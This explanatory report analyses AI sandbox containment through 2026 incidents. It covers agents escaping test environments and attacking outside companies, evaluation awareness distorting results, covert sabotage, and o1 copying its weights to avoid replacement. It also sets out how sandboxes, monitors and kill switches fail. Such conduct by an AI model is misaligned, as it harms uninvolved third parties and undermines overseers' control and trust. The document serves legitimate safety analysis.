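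| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code, mostly because it saw practical obstacles, so it might behave worse where an attack is easier. The rate for Opus 4.8 is probably too low, because in 153 of its 200 runs the exercise was still unfinished when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% is hard to interpret. The model usually said, correctly, that its tool output was fabricated, and it might have been more careful if it had thought real people were involved. Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of their main analysis of the incident reruns for this reason. However, its attacks were outside the scope of the task whether or not the setting was real. A model can also be wrong when it calls its targets simulated, as Mythos 5 was.

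OpenAI says that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions across its own alignment tests. In AISI's simulations, Astra committed one kind of violation more often than Sol, at a rate of 32% compared with 7%. These results could both be correct, since a model can improve on average while getting worse in long security exercises that offer no easy solution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that readers should take evaluation awareness into account.

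### How awareness of a test affects the results

Evaluation awareness can bias the results in either direction. An agent that thinks its surroundings are simulated may decide that an attack would hurt nobody, which would make it look more dangerous than it would be on a system it thought was real. If it also, or instead, suspects that someone is testing its conduct, it may behave well for that reason, which would make it look safer.

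The second effect makes it hard to tell how much newer Claude models have improved. Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of AISI's simulated exercises. Later Claude models considered this much more often and attacked far less, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether these models have become better behaved or better at recognising the test. The transcripts suggested to them that awareness of being tested may partly explain why Opus 5.5 did so well in the incident reruns.

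AISI's and Anthropic's results for the newer models also differ widely. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in at most 1% of AISI's runs, but took a severely harmful action in about a third of Anthropic's. Anthropic counted a wider range of actions, including faking an identity, and its auditor encouraged misbehaviour. One set of scenarios may also have been easier for a model to recognise as a test.

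Making a simulated computer more realistic solves only part of the problem. The set-up that Souly and colleagues built was convincing for ordinary coding jobs, where even the best model picked out the simulated record from a pair only 62% of the time, against 50% for guessing. But models recognised the test more easily when the simulated job gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research. A security challenge with no permitted solution and an uninvolved third party within reach may look similarly contrived.

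The same study shows why an agent's remarks are a poor measure of its awareness. With reasoning switched on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 36.3% of cases, compared with 17.1% for an early version of Claude Opus 4.5. Yet when asked to tell sabotage tests from real use, Opus 4.5 did slightly better. The models in this study date from 2025, but the same problem affects newer ones. Mythos 5 hardly ever mentioned an alignment test during AISI's exercises, but when asked afterwards, it identified such a test in 45% of its answers.

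Agents also sometimes suspect that real work is a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues report that OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the agent says it is in a simulation. An agent that is reckless only when it believes it is in a simulation is still dangerous if it sometimes mistakes real systems for simulated ones.

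## What this means for sandboxes and for claims of escape

Anyone who builds a sandbox has to make assumptions, because nobody can check every setting or foresee everything an agent will try. Five are especially common. A builder who relies on one needs it to hold every time, so a single clear exception shows that it isn't guaranteed, even if it holds in most sandboxes.

| Assumption | Status | What is still unclear |
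|---|---|---|
| The settings are as the owner intended | Refuted | How often ordinary companies make such mistakes |
| The agent learns little about its surroundings | Refuted for agents asked to investigate, largely untested for others | How much an agent learns while doing an unrelated task |
| Permitted services are not exits | Refuted | How many such services have flaws that an agent could find |
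| Separate sandboxes are separate | Refuted where they share a service | Whether agents could find one another with nothing obvious in common |
| An agent told its limits will respect them | Refuted as a guarantee, weakened as a general expectation | How long an instruction holds during a long task |

Even specialists get the settings wrong. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, from the model-testing company Irregular, confirms that internet access was unintentionally available in some of its test environments. AISI gave agents more access than it intended on Zero Energy, and Marchand and colleagues left four unplanned ways out of their containers. Pirch and colleagues examined four popular agents of the OpenClaw type, including one designed for security and one that wraps an existing agent in a protected environment. Several protections failed even against an attacker of modest ability. Established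 operating-system techniques could fix many of these weaknesses, but Pirch and colleagues found that running such agents safely takes careful configuration and detailed knowledge, which many owners will not have.

OpenClaw learned a lot about AISI when asked to. An agent with another job may learn much less, but AISI wrote after its July incident that agents often explore a test environment to understand what they can access. An operator therefore shouldn't rely on an agent's ignorance for protection, and should remove any password that would make the sandbox unsafe if the agent found it.

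In OpenAI's July incident, the way out was the package service that OpenAI let its agents use to install software. Such a service runs outside the sandbox and accepts requests from the agent, so any flaw in it is also a flaw in the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI had a related problem on 20 September, after strengthening its sandboxes. An agent working on a search task sent questions to an outside chatbot through a misconfigured network service, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

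The same package service let OpenAI's agents leave messages for one another across sandboxes. In AISI's incident, agents used a public website instead. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that a rival company's agent had left there. Two sandboxes are separate only if neither can write anywhere that both can read. That is hard to arrange when thousands of sandboxes need the same software.

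Instructions help. An explicit rule stopped two of three models from getting around read-only files, and in every rerun an explicit prohibition stopped Claude Opus 4.7 from attacking a real company. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face despite instructions that restricted them to one flaw, and a reminder to Claude Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within a few turns. Instructions can also leave gaps. OpenAI notes that AISI's prompt named the networks its agents could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain how they could use the internet. The Australian Signals Directorate warns organisations in *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) not to rely solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

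### "No escape was seen in testing"

A developer that sees no escape in many tests can conclude that its sandbox contains the model only if the developer would have noticed an escape, the agents tried as hard as later ones will, they behaved as they would outside a test, and the model in use is no more capable than the one tested. There is now reason to doubt each of these conditions.

Developers have missed escapes for weeks. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in May, and OpenAI did not understand what was happening until July. OpenAI concedes in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Anthropic found three incidents within a day of starting to search its records, which suggests that nobody had searched them properly before.

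Tests also limit how many tokens agents can use, and AISI has found that larger token budgets raise success rates. A test with too few attempts can miss rare escapes. By the statistical method used earlier for AISI's networks, no escapes in 300 attempts is consistent with a true escape rate as high as 1.26%. At that rate, a developer running 10,000 agents would expect about 126 escapes.

Good behaviour in a test is harder to interpret when the model suspects it is being tested. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* that Claude Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. It did so especially often in scenarios about resisting shutdown and working with high autonomy, which are among the most relevant to containment. This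 doesn't prove that suspicion improved the model's behaviour, but a developer can't assume that the model would behave the same way without it.

Tests can also miss a problem. In AISI's tests, Mythos Preview did not begin sabotage on its own when given research tasks. But when AISI started it partway through a record of sabotage, it continued the sabotage at twice the rate of earlier models, usually covertly. A developer that ran only the first set of tests would have missed this. Verma and Tkeshelashvili also point out that Anthropic gave the model a 24-hour alignment review before wider internal use, yet the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, while staff were using it under monitoring.

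A clean result also goes out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt on Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every attempt it completed. Developers would have to repeat the test for every new model, and perhaps for every major update to an old one.

So the argument is not a proof, but an absence of escapes is still evidence. That evidence is stronger when agents had large budgets and many attempts, the environment was hard to recognise as a test, and somebody examined the records. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes that developers write out such reasoning in a structured safety document before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from repeated trial and feedback. OpenAI says it is still working towards a full safety case of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power.

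### How well strong isolation has held up

Defenders of sandboxes can reasonably argue that strong, correctly configured isolation has seldom been shown to fail. The breakouts in SandboxEscapeBench's original results relied on known container weaknesses, and most of the July incidents needed no breakout. OpenAI's network controls also held for a time against an agent that had taken over its virtual machine.

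The type of barrier also matters. The Stack reports that OpenAI chose small virtual machines over containers for its sandboxes, and that the hardware helps isolate each one from the host.

OpenAI has since published results that weaken the reply. In tests described in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, from October, it had its strongest models attack its new barriers with large amounts of computing. The agents escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet and communicated across tasks that were meant to be isolated. "Seldom" may still be right, but agents have now broken through strong isolation, at least at the level of a single barrier. OpenAI was looking for such failures to fix them, and the next barrier may still stop an agent that gets through one.

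Several barriers protect far better than one if they fail independently. If each of three barriers had a 5% chance of failing against an agent, all three would fail about once in 8,000 attempts (0.05³). But if one stolen administrator password opened all three, the chance of all three failing could be close to 5%. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers after the September incident.

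The reply also depends heavily on the sandbox being "correctly configured". Whether it holds then depends on whether the owner has made a mistake rather than on what the agent can do, and mistaken settings caused much of what went wrong in 2026. An owner who wants to rely on the reply needs evidence about their own sandbox. One way to get it is to run a strong agent against the sandbox with permission to try everything.

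### What testers and developers have changed

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the July incident. On 1 October, it said in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it could resume most of its testing because it had made three changes with support from the National Cyber Security Centre.

The first change restricts internet access, which protects people and organisations outside the test. Staff now have to justify giving agents access, which used to be the default. AISI had given agents an open connection because real attackers have one, so an agent with less access may score lower than the same model would if an attacker used it. AISI said in its incident report that it would build fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges to keep them as realistic as possible.

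AISI also monitors tests as they run, so it can flag or block out-of-scope actions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* quotes Ollie Whitehouse, the National Cyber Security Centre's chief technology officer, as saying that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". Monitoring makes a test only slightly less realistic if the agent can't see it, but an agent that finds signs of monitoring has another clue that it is in a test.

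AISI now also designs its tests for the possibility that a capable model will try to go beyond its task, and it checks that the agent can solve each task by the intended route. These checks probably make the tests safer and their results more accurate, since an impossible task is a poor measure of skill and may lead an agent to cheat. AISI therefore has to study separately how agents react to impossible tasks, preferably in a full simulation.

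#### OpenAI's offline training

OpenAI made its first changes in August. According to SecurityWeek, the company moved programs written by models into stronger sandboxes and rearranged its networks so that taking over one job would not be enough for an agent to reach the internet or internal networks. It also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

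In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out a fuller system, which 日本時事新聞 describes in detail. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without a live internet connection, behind three layers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine that separates its work from the underlying computer, and a network boundary around the whole cluster. Groups of OpenAI's strongest models keep trying to get through these layers. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it calls security staff and stops the job automatically.

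OpenAI also built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. In September, its monitoring detected the agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began to investigate three minutes later, but it took two and a half hours to stop the work. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the existing stop mechanism had failed. The new control acts on the servers that run the model, so it works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function. It protects against a slow response, but only after a person or a monitoring system has recognised the problem.

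Offline training may make models worse at recognising live systems. A model that has only encountered copies of the internet could reasonably treat the next website as another copy, and Mythos 5 made this mistake on the real internet. OpenAI's new arrangement could strengthen the same habit in its own models. This is a conjecture, and a developer could test it by comparing how well models trained offline and online recognise a live system.

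A sandbox also contains a model for only part of the time it is in use. Before a public release, OpenAI's staff use the model outside the sandbox, where it can reach the internet and the company's internal messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and relies more then on the model's alignment, filters and monitoring. A model has to pass a safety review before this internal use, but the review has the same difficulties as any other argument based on good behaviour in tests.

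#### Anthropic's instructions to testers

Anthropic's post of 31 August asks outside testers to state the scope in every prompt, as an instruction. This protects against an agent that is mistaken about what it may do, but it doesn't physically stop one that ignores the instruction.

Clear instructions also make tests less like ordinary work, where users often give agents a vague request and a login that opens far more than the job needs. A test with carefully stated limits is useful for measuring whether an agent follows them, but it may overstate how well the agent would work out unstated limits. Evaluators could run both versions, with the vaguer one in a simulation with no way out.

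### Four questions for a claim of escape

"Escape" can mean anything from finding an open connection to running beyond anyone's control. Four questions help separate these cases. Did the agent break a working boundary? Had someone told it to? Did it act outside its scope? Did it keep running, or copy itself, beyond its operators' control?

The last question is easy to confuse with the first. The agent's commands usually run in the sandbox, while the model that writes them runs on the developer's servers. An agent that breaks out can therefore send commands to more machines, but the developer can still stop it by stopping the model. To become independent, it would have to obtain the model's weights (the very large set of numbers that make up the model) and run them on other hardware, or find another model to continue its work. Programs it had left on other machines could also keep running,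 but they would be ordinary software.

| Case | Broke a working boundary? | Told to? | Acted outside its scope? | Ran or copied itself beyond control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 in a security challenge, 2024 | No, it used a misconfiguration | No | Arguably | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview's sandbox test, April 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes, by publishing details | No known case |
| OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026 | Yes | No | Yes | Unnoticed for days, but no known copy |
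| Claude and OpenAI models in Irregular's tests | No | No | Yes | No known case |
| Agents in AISI's tests, July 2026 | No | No | Yes | No known case |
| OpenAI's research model, September 2026 | Partly, through a gap in a filter | Not reported | Yes | It ran for over two hours after detection |

The September case shows that a breakout can be hard to distinguish from the use of an open route. OpenAI's filter blocked most traffic, but a mistake in its settings left a gap. TechSpot calls the incident an escape, which is fair if the reader also learns that the agent got only limited access and used it to ask a chatbot questions.

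#### o1 and Mythos Preview

The o1 case dates from September 2024, and that model is now far behind the best. OpenAI's system card, the safety report that came with the model, describes a capture-the-flag challenge whose target had failed to start. While looking for the target, an early version of o1 found that a misconfiguration had exposed the controls for the test's containers, and it used them to get the flag. The model took an open route and stayed within OpenAI's test system, although people have often retold the case as a breakout. OpenAI considered the behaviour harmless and comparable to a system administrator's troubleshooting, but also an early sign of a model pursuing its goal by gaining more access than anyone had expected.

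An early version of Mythos Preview escaped from a restricted computer in a test described in Anthropic's April 2026 system card. The computer could reach only a few services, and a simulated user told the model to escape and send a message to the researcher in charge. The model did both, then posted details of its method on several public websites without being asked.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili list this among the signs that a model could slip out of human control. Their brief summary omits the instruction to escape, which makes it look as if the model broke out unprompted. The instruction doesn't justify dismissing the whole case, though, because the model published the details without being asked. The test is good evidence that the model could break out and some evidence of poor judgement about scope, but no evidence that it wanted to get away. Anthropic considers the released version "greatly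 improved", though it still found some reckless and deceptive behaviour.

#### Claims of self-replication

The most alarming claims concern models that copy themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), Pan and colleagues put two downloadable models in agent scaffolds and told them to copy themselves. One made a separate, running copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the other did so in 90%.

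The main reply is that the experiment left out most of what would make self-replication dangerous. The models' weights were already on the machine, nothing prevented the agents from copying them, and the researchers had asked for the copies and could delete them. On the four questions, the agents broke no boundary, followed their instructions and stayed under control. The experiment does show that a model can carry out the technical steps of self-replication, which was less obvious in 2024 than it is now.

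A separate claim from December 2024 was that o1 had tried to copy itself to avoid being replaced. It came from tests by Apollo Research. In about 2% of cases in one test, o1 found a memo about its replacement and tried to copy what it took to be its own weights over the new model. The files were fake, so nothing could have escaped. The test gives evidence of what a model might attempt in a scenario that pushes it towards such behaviour, but hardly any evidence of whether the attempt would succeed.

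An agent copying itself without help would need to get hold of its weights, obtain computing power, pay for it and keep the copy running. AISI's RepliBench benchmark tests these steps separately. The models of early 2025 could do many of the individual tasks but had trouble with identity checks and with setting up a copy that would last. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 tracked simplified versions of such tasks. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the report found early signs of these abilities only under tightly controlled experimental conditions.

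Those results are now old. Mythos 5 has since opened an account on a real website, so identity checks may be less of an obstacle than they were. OpenAI's agents also ran code on dozens of another company's machines. Neither case was self-replication, because the agents spread programs but not the models themselves. Obtaining the weights of a leading proprietary model would probably be the hardest step, since developers guard them closely. That step is trivial for downloadable models, because anyone can get a copy.

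#### The argument over July

Press accounts of the Hugging Face incident generally called it an escape. Fortune (2026) wrote that OpenAI's models had "escaped a controlled testing environment", and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* said that they "broke out". Both descriptions are right by the first question, because the agents got past working controls by exploiting flaws that nobody had planted. The case is more serious than the Mythos Preview test because nobody had told the agents to do this.

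The word "escape" does not fit the other July incidents. AISI stated that its agents had not escaped their sandbox, and OpenAI wrote that Irregular's test "did not involve a sophisticated sandbox escape". These statements are accurate, but they address only whether the agents broke out of a sandbox. The agents still attacked or deceived outsiders who had nothing to do with the tests and would have had little reason to care whether a boundary had been broken.

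Commentators also disagreed about how much the Hugging Face incident mattered. Platformer's columnist, who disclosed that their fiancé works at Anthropic, thought few people were ready to face its implications. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged his colleagues in cybersecurity to put it in perspective, while accepting that AI was making real advances in attacking systems. Marcus, in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, expected more incidents of the same type. Several more came to light within weeks, and OpenAI had another in September.

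Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports that commentators wondered whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's incidents were a publicity stunt to show how powerful their models were. The suspicion is understandable, because a company that sells AI for security work may benefit if people think its models are dangerously capable, and each company wrote the first account of what its own models had done.

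OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged the attack. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it five days before OpenAI announced its involvement, METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records, and the incident contributed to costly delays in OpenAI's training. According to another article in Fortune (2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions about the attack, which would be odd if OpenAI had staged it for publicity. AISI, which does not sell models, reported its own incident in August.

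The milder charge that a company can describe a real event in a way that suits it, for example by stressing the model's abilities and saying less about the company's mistakes, is harder to dismiss. Calling the attack "unprecedented", as an OpenAI spokesperson did to Fortune, draws attention to the model and away from the warnings that staff had missed in May and June. Outside investigators could check much of what the agents did, but OpenAI had excluded its own safeguards and response from their review.
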